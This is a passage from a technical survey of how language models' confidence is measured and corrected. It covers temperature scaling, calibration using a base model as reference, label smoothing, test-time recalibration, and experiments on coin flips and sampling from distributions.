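Developers also publish general principles for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Kalai and colleagues note that the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much.

A principle that ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, rules out the usual benchmark scoring, in which a wrong answer scores no lower than declining. But it doesn't specify a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and no answer some value v in between. Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right is above v, and the ranking holds whether v is 0.01 or 0.99. A model that guesses at nearly everything and one that declines nearly everything could therefore both be consistent with the principle.

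A single threshold for every situation would not be much better. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. Users rarely state a threshold, so the model has to judge from context how much a mistake would matter. A principle can require that judgment, but the model still has to work out the answer in each case.

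Developers can put a written principle in the prompt, where it works like any other instruction and doesn't change the model's weights. They can also use it in training, to write example answers, to choose between answers in preference training, or to grade answers in reinforcement learning. In all of these training methods, the principle affects the model's calibration only through the many individual cases the model learns from. An example answer that says "I don't know" teaches the model to recognize its own ignorance if it didn't know the answer, but to withhold correct answers if it did.

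### Learning to hedge from written examples

The SYNTH training dataset provides a small test of whether models can learn to express uncertainty from examples written to a specification. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how SYNTH's developers generated almost 80 billion tokens of text from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used it for all of training, with no separate post-training. They specified that 20% of the questions should call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because otherwise a model would learn that every question has a confident answer. The reasoning before each answer also contains symbols that mark how certain individual steps are.

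To find out whether the symbols meant anything, the developers asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles. They used another language model to split the responses into individual claims and check each one against the subject's article. They then compared responses whose reasoning had mostly "certain" symbols with those whose reasoning had mostly "uncertain" ones.

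| Model size (parameters) | Facts supported: mostly certain | Facts supported: mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| About 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| About 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

In the three larger models, the symbols carried some information about accuracy. These models also stated about 15–20% fewer facts when their reasoning was mostly uncertain. The smallest model stated slightly fewer facts too, but their accuracy did not change.

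This is evidence of discrimination, not calibration, because no symbol stands for a particular probability. Even when the largest model's reasoning was mostly certain, the articles supported only half of its facts, though some of the rest may have been true but missing from the articles. The test also covered symbols in the reasoning, not hedging words in the answer, which most users would read.

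It isn't clear that the models were judging their own knowledge. The model that generated the training text had the relevant Wikipedia passage in its prompt when it wrote the symbols, so the symbols could not reflect what a model trained on that text would later remember. The trained models may instead have learned which kinds of subjects tend to come with symbols marking uncertainty. Moon similarly concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are difficult in general, because its trained decisions about when to answer were no better than decisions based on how often other models got the same questions right. Qwen2.5-7B, however, learned more from labels based on its own knowledge than from labels based on another model's.

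In a further test on the subjects of 600 Wikipedia articles that were not in SYNTH, the largest model declined to describe 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects in its training data. OLMoE, a model trained on web text with about the same number of active parameters, declined only 7%, but its training data probably covered many of them. When the SYNTH model answered, the share of checkable facts that were correct fell from 82% on familiar subjects to 62% on unfamiliar ones. It had learned to decline much more often when it lacked the knowledge, but not often enough to keep its answers as reliable as they were on familiar subjects.

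## Correcting confidence with fixed design choices

An instruction about confidence works only if the model follows it. A fixed correction doesn't have this requirement, because a program changes the confidence after the model has computed it. Developers can also build a fixed adjustment into training. Neither approach teaches the model anything new about the questions.

### Temperature scaling

On a multiple-choice question, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

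probability of option i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the option's logit and the sum runs over all the options. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. Suppose a model produces the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 on each of 100 questions.

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 4 | 83% | 58% | 58% |
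| Second choice | 2 | 11% | 21% | 21% |
| Third choice | 1 | 4% | 13% | 13% |
| Fourth choice | 0 | 2% | 8% | 8% |

Before the correction, the model is 83% confident in answers that are right 58% of the time, so its ECE is .25. A temperature of 2 brings the ECE close to zero and lowers the average log loss from 1.32 to 1.11, without changing which 58 questions the model gets right.

Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model's top choice stays the same and accuracy can't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits guarantees this.

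Changing the temperature preserves the order of options within a question but can change the order of questions by confidence. Suppose a model gives 60% and 40% to the two options on one question, and on another gives 62% to its first choice and splits the rest evenly among three others. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers its confidence in those first choices to 55% and 42%, so it is now more confident on the first question. AUROC can therefore change slightly when questions have more than two options.

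The guarantee also doesn't extend to answers several tokens long, because language models apply the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro show that a higher temperature can even make a model's output less varied. For example, suppose 40% of responses begin with a word that always leads to answer A, and 60% begin with a word that leads equally often to B or C. At a temperature of 2, the first word's probabilities become 45% and 55%, while B and C remain equally likely. Confidence in A, the most common answer, rises from 40% to 45%.

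### Choosing the temperature

Developers can't tell from the logits whether 83% is too high. To find out, they collect questions with known answers and choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on them. They are fitting only one number, so the risk of fitting chance patterns is low, but a very small set can still produce a bad temperature. If the model happens to get every question in the set right, the best temperature is zero, which would turn every confidence into 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

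*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate neural networks and compared it with more flexible corrections, including matrix scaling, which lets every logit affect every other. Mattei and Loureiro found that the statistician D. R. Cox had used the same parameter in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

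| Task | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 classes (ResNet 110) | .165 | .013 | .255 |
| Bird species (ResNet 50) | .092 | .019 | .211 |
| News articles in 20 categories | .080 | .041 | .091 |
| Reuters articles in 8 categories | .009 | .009 | .016 |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has about 10,000 numbers to fit and does worse than no correction. The success of a single number suggests that these networks were overconfident in much the same way on every image. Guo and colleagues suggest that they became overconfident because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident. In one stage of training, a network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on them got worse. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*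 (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, so greater accuracy does not inevitably lead to overconfidence.

Desai and Durrett found that temperature scaling further reduced the calibration error of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on familiar material. A single correction may also suit post-trained models, because their overconfidence is widespread. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made calibration worse in every language tested, even those that the training data probably didn't include. But tasks can need corrections of different sizes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a new temperature for every model and dataset, and defends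 this as a normal part of adapting a model to a new use.

### Using the base model as a reference

Labeled questions are expensive in subjects such as medicine, where an expert has to write the answer key. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model instead of labels, since it is usually better calibrated than its post-trained version. A developer gives both models the same unlabeled questions and looks for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

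Matching the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's on every question overcorrects. Suppose the base model is 60% confident on average and gets 60% of questions right, and post-training raises accuracy to 70%. If the post-trained model copied the base model's confidence, it would be underconfident by 10 points. The gap comes from questions on which the two models choose different options, because there the base model's confidence is in its own answer, not the post-trained model's.

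These disagreements also distort the temperature. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model gives A 95% while the base model gives it 40%. Raising the temperature lowers A's probability toward 50% but never below it, so an infinite temperature gives the closest match to the base model. Enough such questions would push up the temperature for all the others. Luo and colleagues state that an infinite temperature fits best for any number of options, whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share, but this is too broad. With four options, a finite temperature can fit best if the post-trained model gives the base model's choice almost as much probability as its own.

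Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), drops the questions on which the models disagree and fits the temperature to the rest. This could err in the other direction, since models probably disagree more often on hard questions, where overconfidence tends to be worse. In practice it worked about as well as using labels. The table shows ECE averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

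| Model | No correction | DACA, no labels | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | .164 | .084 | .087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .237 | .086 | .097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .162 | .095 | .086 |
| Llama 3 70B | .129 | .078 | .084 |

Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject, and each subject had few labeled questions. So DACA's small lead on three of the models doesn't mean that a base model is a better guide than actual outcomes.

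The base model can come from a different developer than the model it corrects. Luo and colleagues used small base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to correct GPT-4o's confidence on medical exam questions, which reduced its ECE from .212 to between .070 and .080. The best calibrated of the three base models gave the lowest ECE.

They also corrected versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of post-training, again on medical questions. The uncorrected ECE was .149 after training on example answers, .251 after DPO and .252 after reinforcement learning. The increase after DPO supports the earlier evidence from Mistral-7B that preference training causes much of the overconfidence. DACA reduced all three ECEs to .06 or less.

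The method can't fix an error that both models share. If the base model has learned a common misconception and the post-trained model repeats it, the two agree, so the question stays in the set and counts as evidence that high confidence is justified.

An early version of a model can play a similar role within a single training run. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) finds that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and become overconfident later. Its method adds penalties that keep later predictions close to the early ones.

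### Choices made before and during training

Label smoothing changes the answers that a model trains on. Normally the target is 100% for the right option and 0% for the rest. Smoothing mixes this with an equal share for every option, as in the formula in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025):

new target = (1 − ε) × old target + ε/K

where K is the number of options and ε is a small number that the developer picks. With four options and an ε of 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the right option and 2.5% for each of the others.

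Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the average target, so if an option has a probability p of being right, the model does best by giving it (1 − ε)p + ε/K. In this example, an option with a 70% chance of being right would get 65.5%. Smoothing would thus make a calibrated model underconfident, and it helps only when it offsets overconfidence from another source.

Desai and Durrett found that label smoothing helped calibrate BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar material, where extra doubt is more likely to be justified. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that it can preserve calibration while larger language models are trained on example answers. They attribute its much weaker effect in some settings to the size of the models' vocabularies and internal representations.

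Another proposal is to adjust a network before it sees any real data. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that untrained networks, whose weights are random, are often highly confident in their meaningless answers. They first trained each network on random noise, pairing every input with a random label and drawing new pairs at each step. Since the noise contains no information about the label, the network does best by giving each of ten classes a probability of about 10%. When the network is then trained on real images, its confidence starts low and rises with its accuracy.

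Their preprint tested simple feedforward networks with two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Warm-up training with random noise reduced calibration error at every depth and data size, most in deeper networks trained on few images. It also lowered confidence on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, suggests that initial overconfidence can lead to hallucination in generative AI.

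The preprint's experiments included no language models, and there is reason to doubt that the result applies to them. Base models also start from random weights, yet they are usually well calibrated after training on text, and much of the overconfidence in language models appears during post-training. The effect was strongest when data was scarce, whereas language models train on enormous amounts of text.

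### When the questions change

Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit a temperature come from the same distribution as the questions the model faces later. In the first example, a temperature of 2 lowered the model's confidence from 83% to 58%. If the model later produces the same logits on harder questions and gets 40% of them right, it is overconfident by 18 points. If the questions are easier and it gets 83% right, the correction makes it underconfident by 25 points.

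Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, propose a method called SECL that updates the correction when the questions seem to have changed. It doesn't need labeled answers, because it uses a model's judgment of its own answers, P(True), to correct its stated confidence. It works as follows:

1. A detector tracks how spread out the model's token probabilities are and raises an alarm when they drift from their running average.
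2. After an alarm, the model answers the next 50 questions and states its confidence in each answer. It also judges whether its answer and several alternatives are true, and a formula turns these judgments into its answer's share of the total.
3. If the stated confidence and this share differ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, training moves the stated confidence toward the share. The target covers half the gap, up to a maximum of 7.5 points. If the model states 90% and the share is 30%, the target is 82.5%.
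4. The changes go into a small adapter, which keeps them when the next alarm comes.

Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on a stream of 2,000 questions, with 500 each from grade-school math, MMLU, grade-school science and TruthfulQA. SECL trained on 6% to 26% of the stream, depending on the model.

| Model | ECE: before | ECE: after | ECE: after, reversed order | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
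|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | .170 | .050 | .068 | .51 | .59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .225 | .083 | .189 | .68 | .64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .256 | .056 | .149 | .56 | .55 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | .251 | .110 | .173 | .60 | .52 |

SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78% with the four sets in their original order but by only 16% to 60% in reverse, so the result depends heavily on which set comes first. AUROC fell in three of the four models. The self-judgments that SECL learns from had AUROCs of .65 to .72, so a developer who mainly wants to identify wrong answers would do better to use those judgments directly, although this takes more compute.

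Corrections fitted to labeled answers achieved a lower ECE than SECL, but Hedna and colleagues object that the corrections squeezed confidence into a narrow range, such as 44% to 56% for Llama. If this was the 3B model, the narrow range was probably appropriate, because that model's original stated confidence had an AUROC of .51, barely better than chance. With such a weak signal, a calibrated model would report roughly its average accuracy every time.

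SECL also depends on labels more than it seems to, because Hedna and colleagues chose its settings, including the length of each training burst, by comparing results on questions with known answers. Llama 3.2 3B's ECE was .050 with bursts of 50 questions and .114 with bursts of 20. The detector has no access to outcomes, so it could miss a change that makes the model less accurate without changing how spread out its token probabilities are.

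The method also needs a model whose self-judgments are better calibrated than its stated confidence. Qwen2.5 3B's self-judgments were worse calibrated, and SECL did not improve its calibration. When Hedna and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.2 3B toward the agreement among ten sampled answers, its ECE rose from .170 to .432. A developer without labeled answers would have had no direct way to see that the correction had made calibration worse.

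## Showing a model samples versus stating the probabilities

To compare exposure with specification directly, researchers need a random process whose true probabilities they know, such as flipping a coin or rolling a die. They can then either state those probabilities to a model or show it samples drawn from them. Factual questions don't work for this comparison, because nobody knows the exact probability that a model's answer is right.

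Experiments on random processes measure distributional calibration, which is how closely the frequencies of a model's outputs match a requested distribution. If 600 people each ask a model to roll a fair die, it should give each number about 100 times.

These results are only indirect evidence about a model's confidence in its answers, because no roll of a die is right or wrong. A model that always rolls a 4 may still give the correct probability of one in six for each number. Another model could simulate dice perfectly and still assign 95% confidence to answers that are right half the time. The experiments are useful here because they show how well models learn a probability from samples and from explicit statements.

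Models are bad at following a stated distribution unless trained to do so. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When each request asked for a single number, 10 of the 11 failed on every distribution. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that leading models can convert a supplied random number into a sample from a requested distribution, but can't reliably produce the sample on their own. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama 3.1 followed a stated bias more closely when the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes instead of one, but all four wordings tested left a noticeable error.

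### Two ways to train on one distribution

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow stated distributions and compared two kinds of training target. Full-distribution training gives the model the probability of every valid output, while single-draw training gives it one output drawn at random from the same distribution.

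Suppose the prompt asks for a random choice with a 60% chance of A, 30% of B and 10% of C, and the model currently gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The loss in full-distribution training is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.105

This loss is zero only when the model's probabilities match the target. In single-draw training, the loss is the log score of whichever letter came up, which is 0.22 for A, 1.90 for B and 3.00 for C. Averaged over many draws, it is 1.003, which is the first loss (0.105) plus a constant of 0.898 that doesn't depend on the model. Both losses are therefore lowest at the same probabilities.

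They differ in how much one example can teach. The table shows how hard each example pushes the model's raw scores up or down.

| Training example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | −.20 | +.15 | +.05 |
| Draw of A (60% of draws) | +.20 | −.15 | −.05 |
| Draw of B (30% of draws) | −.80 | +.85 | −.05 |
| Draw of C (10% of draws) | −.80 | −.15 | +.95 |
| Average over all draws | −.20 | +.15 | +.05 |

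The model already chooses A too often, yet 60% of the draws push it further toward A. The rarer draws of B and C outweigh this, but only over many examples.

When an output has several tokens, full-distribution training calculates the correct probabilities for the next token at each step. If the valid outputs are 12, 15 and 30, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with 90% probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 2 with 67% probability and 5 with 33%.

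Both methods used the same prompts, which named a distribution and its settings and asked for one random number. So the prompt explicitly specified the distribution even in single-draw training, and the methods differed only in their training target.

### Results at equal and unequal budgets

Baldelli and colleagues trained adapters for 12 models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. They trained on 24 families of distributions and held out 12 others. Some held-out families resembled the training ones, while others were quite new, such as a distribution with four separate peaks. The researchers drew 1,000 numbers from each model for each test prompt.

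Sampling error here is the average distance between the model's numbers and where they should have been, divided by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target distribution. Full-distribution training and single-draw training both reduced this error by a median factor of two to four. Full-distribution training used 189 updates, and single-draw training used 1,988. To separate the effect of the training target from the effect of the extra updates, the researchers repeated full-distribution training on four models with 2,016 updates.

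| Model and test | Before | Full distribution, 189 updates | Full distribution, 2,016 updates | Single draws, 1,988 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, new families | .36 | .18 | .17 | .17 |
| Qwen3 14B, new families | .25 | .10 | .13 | .12 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new families | .25 | .14 | .15 | .16 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, new families | .64 | .15 | .10 | .11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, new settings | .36 | .29 | .11 | .09 |
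| Qwen3 14B, new settings | .23 | .07 | .04 | .05 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new settings | .27 | .15 | .07 | .09 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, new settings | .77 | .06 | .03 | .05 |

Training on single draws and training on full distributions gave statistically indistinguishable results when the number of updates was about the same. Single draws had at first looked better on new settings of familiar distributions, but the difference disappeared when full-distribution training ran longer.

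Baldelli and colleagues never tried single draws with fewer updates, so it isn't clear that single draws need ten times as many. An equal number of updates also doesn't mean equal information, since the longer run repeated the same exact targets many times.

This is encouraging for training on right-or-wrong outcomes, because a developer who wants calibrated confidence usually can't supply the full distribution. If the result for random numbers carries over, training without stated probabilities is noisier but doesn't make the final calibration worse.

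The choice of training distributions may matter more than the form of the target. Baldelli and colleagues also tested a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that trains on full distributions, all of them uniform. The Zhang method used about seven times as many updates as the Baldelli group's own 189-update training, but its error in token probabilities was 2.7 to 5.7 times as high. The Baldelli group suggests that the Zhang method did worse because its training included no uneven distributions.

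Training generally worked better than a fixed correction or a special prompt. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt in hindsight, only the smallest untrained model beat both of its trained versions. One prompt asked the model to write a random string and use it as a seed. On new settings, this reduced GPT-OSS 20B's sampling error from .77 to .31, compared with .06 for full-distribution training. Several other models given this prompt often failed to produce a valid number.

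### Transfer to ordinary requests and the cost to arithmetic

The training prompts asked only for numbers, but the effect carried over to requests in ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 prompts such as "Choose a random first name" and sampled 100 answers to each. Both methods significantly increased the share of distinct answers in 8 of the 12 models, typically two- to sevenfold. The share fell in the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen model.

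Training can make a model's answers more varied and still leave them poorly calibrated. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3 14B originally chose Wednesday 80% of the time. After training, its most common answer still came up about 40% of the time, while a fair choice would give each day at most 20%. Names and cities have no agreed target distribution, so the researchers could measure only variety.

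Full-distribution training produced more variety than training on single draws mainly because it was stopped early. In Qwen3 14B, for example, the median number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 2 to 211 with full-distribution training, compared with 91 for single draws. When full-distribution training ran longer, the median rose only to 54.

Training also made some models worse at math. On 100 grade-school problems, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 62% to 2% after full-distribution training and 3% after single-draw training. Qwen3 14B scored 86% before training, and 90% and 88% after the same two kinds of training. Averaged over all 12 models, the estimated score fell from .65 to .53 and .55, respectively. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage models from working through a problem. If so, the decline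 comes from the format of the examples and not from learning probabilities.

### Learning people's frequencies from single answers

The single draws in that experiment came from mathematical formulas. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used people's answers instead, training four small chat models on individual responses to three large social surveys. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and a survey question, and the target was one respondent's answer.

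They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the earlier example, the target probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% give

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = .46

and the model's 80%, 15% and 5% give .665. The collision ratio is .665/.46, or about 1.45. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, which means that the model repeats itself more than people do. A ratio below 1 means that its answers are too varied.

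Before training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model's median ratio on every survey was between 0.9 and 1.1. One survey had 18,270 combinations of question and group, most of which could not have appeared in the first 3,000 examples, so the models must have learned something general about how much people's answers vary.

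Training on a small dataset can push the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1, but early training on that survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before it recovered. Chance may be part of the reason. Suppose the true split is 50–50, but small samples lead half of the trained models to learn 60–40 and the other half 40–60. The models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%.

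Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the loss used in full-distribution training. In the example, the gap is .205 and the limit is √.105, or about .32. As training brings the loss toward zero, the gap must shrink too, so ordinary training on example answers has no built-in tendency to make a model repeat itself. In another test, on computer programs, two models started too varied and two too repetitive, and training moved all four toward the human level.

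But a collision ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right frequencies. In the example, a model that gave A 10%, B 30% and C 60% would have a ratio of exactly 1, even though it swapped the probabilities of A and C.

### Coin flips in a prompt

A prompt can also contain samples or stated probabilities. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) compared the two using base and chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They measured the probability each model gave to "heads" as the next word after text such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on".

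Every model favored heads from the start. Whatever bias the prompt stated, base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Chat models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated probability of heads was 0% or 100%.

Showing the model coin flips worked better than stating the probabilities. Three flips moved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions significantly closer to the coin's true bias. More flips moved them closer still, but some gap remained even after 100. Model size made no clear difference in a separate family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

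Gupta and colleagues compared the models with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how evidence should change a belief. For a coin, the rule amounts to adding up counts. Suppose a model starts out as if it had already seen 7 heads and 3 tails, so it expects heads 70% of the time. It then sees ten flips, of which two are heads. Its new estimate should be

(7 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 45%

After 100 flips with 20 heads, the predicted probability of heads should be 27/110, or about 25%. A poor starting belief can keep predictions wrong for some time even if every update is correct. Gupta and colleagues conclude that poor starting beliefs explain most of the models' errors.

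That conclusion is a little generous. To track a coin whose bias changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips, they had to assume that the models gradually forget earlier flips. After each flip, the old counts shrink by a factor γ before the new flip is added. Once there have been many flips, the rule becomes

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest flip

where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The best-fitting γ was .88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and .47 for the chat version. If the estimate is 70% and the next flip is tails, it falls to 62% in the base model and 33% in the chat model. For someone who had seen 100 flips and believed the coin's bias was fixed, it would fall by less than a point. Some forgetting makes sense when a coin can change, but a model that reacts this strongly to one flip can't hold a steady estimate of 70%.

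Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in *BayesBench*. They showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven chat models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

### Why models respond differently to the two forms

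Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested nine open chat models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. All but Llama 3.1 8B are newer than the models in Gupta and colleagues' study. In the six models they could examine most closely, they measured each model's belief about a coin by the probability it assigned to heads as the next outcome, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, and by its stated estimate of how many of the next 100 flips would be heads.

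In the smaller models, which had more effect, a record of flips or a stated rate, depended on whether the output measured was the next-outcome probability or the model's stated estimate. When Li and colleagues changed a record of 64 flips from 25% heads to 75%, Llama 3.1 8B's next-outcome probability rose by about 37 points, but the same change in a stated rate raised it by less than one point. The three smaller models' stated estimates, however, moved by 1 to 16 points after a 50-point change in the record and by 25 to 50 points after the same change in a stated rate or an instruction.

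So Gupta and colleagues' result holds for a model's next-word predictions, but not necessarily for what the model reports when asked. This may help explain why token probability and stated confidence often disagree. The difference is smaller in some larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the stated estimate followed the record of flips almost perfectly.

The division likely arises because each form of evidence resembles one kind of response. A list of flips looks like text to continue, and text prediction has given the model a great deal of practice at continuing patterns. A stated rate is already a number, so the model can repeat it as an estimate. To predict the next outcome from that rate, the model must also convert it into probabilities for its own next word.

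Li and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B do the conversion in writing. When the model counted the heads in a record before giving its estimate, the estimate moved by 48 points for a 50-point change in the evidence. When it wrote out 16 simulated flips of a coin with a stated probability before predicting the next outcome, the effect of that probability on its prediction rose from 5 points to 46.

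Training doesn't require this kind of conversion. Single draws and full distributions push the weights toward the same probabilities, and the model doesn't have to interpret the target. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model must already know how to use the information in it. Baldelli and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn this through exposure to examples. Their prompts always stated the distribution, and after training, the models followed stated distributions that they had never seen in training.

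A stated probability also doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. A rate of 75% could come from 4 flips or 4,000, whereas a list of the flips or their totals shows the number. Li and colleagues therefore measured how many new flips would carry as much weight as a model's existing belief. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier flips carry the weight of 64 new ones, whether the prompt lists them or gives only the totals. Across the nine models, they carried the weight of 20 to 53 new flips when listed and 9 to 151 when given only as totals. Larger models were no closer to 64.

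The weight a model gives to earlier flips affects its later predictions, even when its current prediction would be the same. Suppose a model expects 75% heads after seeing 64 flips, and then sees 16 more with 25% heads. Weighting every flip equally gives an estimate of 65%. If the 64 old flips count as 9, the estimate falls to 43%, and if they count as 151, it falls to 70%.

The problem largely disappeared when the models wrote the counts into their reasoning before answering. They then gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips in either form. But their answers depended on the written count, even when that count was wrong.

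## What trained confidence tracks and how far it carries

A factual question, unlike a simulated coin, has no known probability, so a model trained to give calibrated confidence has to base it on some cue. How far its calibration carries to new subjects depends on that cue. The model might use how firmly it favors one answer, which it could do on any question. It might also use what it has learned about the kinds of questions it usually gets right, which helps only with questions of those kinds.

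### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a question before answering it. The approach follows Kadavath and colleagues' early work on self-prediction.

The questions came from exams in many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medical exams (MedMCQA), and generated arithmetic such as 48,213 × 87. The academic and arithmetic questions had versions with 4 and 10 options, making five datasets in all. The researchers kept whole categories out of training. For example, they trained models on anatomy and surgery, then tested them on ophthalmology and skin disease.

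The models had to choose an option immediately, without reasoning. The researchers could then calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. H is zero when one option has all the probability and ln M when all options are equally likely, so consistency runs from 0 to 1. Consistency doesn't depend on which option is correct, as these invented cases show.

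| Probabilities of four options | Accuracy if the first is correct | Accuracy if the second is correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91%, 3%, 3%, 3% | .91 | .03 | .71 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | .40 | .30 | .08 |
| 25% each | .25 | .25 | 0 |

Each model was trained with an adapter and a probe. The probe converts the network's internal activity after reading a question into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared gap between this number and the original model's accuracy on the question. Because the target was a probability, which is more precise feedback than a right-or-wrong mark, noisy marks can't explain anything the models still failed to learn.

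Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy on the held-out categories, with an average correlation of .04. After training, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of .73 with accuracy, and every model improved on every dataset. Some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a percentage, because the researchers could not meaningfully use an untrained probe as the baseline.

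### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

A high correlation with accuracy doesn't show what the confidence is based on. On the held-out medical subjects, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (.94) than with accuracy (.81). On the held-out arithmetic questions with four options, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (.99) than with consistency (.84). Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

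Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic category was multiplication by a one-digit number. The models had trained on addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers and on multiplication with longer ones, so they had seen their own results on very similar problems. Ophthalmology is much less similar to anatomy and surgery than these arithmetic categories are to each other.

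To check this explanation, the researchers took the models trained on each of the five datasets and tested them on the held-out categories of all five. The table shows the correlation of trained confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the models. A positive figure means confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
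|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −.13 |

Models trained on the other subjects gave confidence that followed consistency rather than accuracy on arithmetic too. Predicting accuracy on arithmetic therefore depended on training on similar questions, because these models should also have managed it if it were simply easy.

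The researchers also used a separate model that turns text into numbers to measure how much each of 38,581 test questions differed in meaning from its 100 nearest training questions. The more a question differed, the closer the trained confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of .49.

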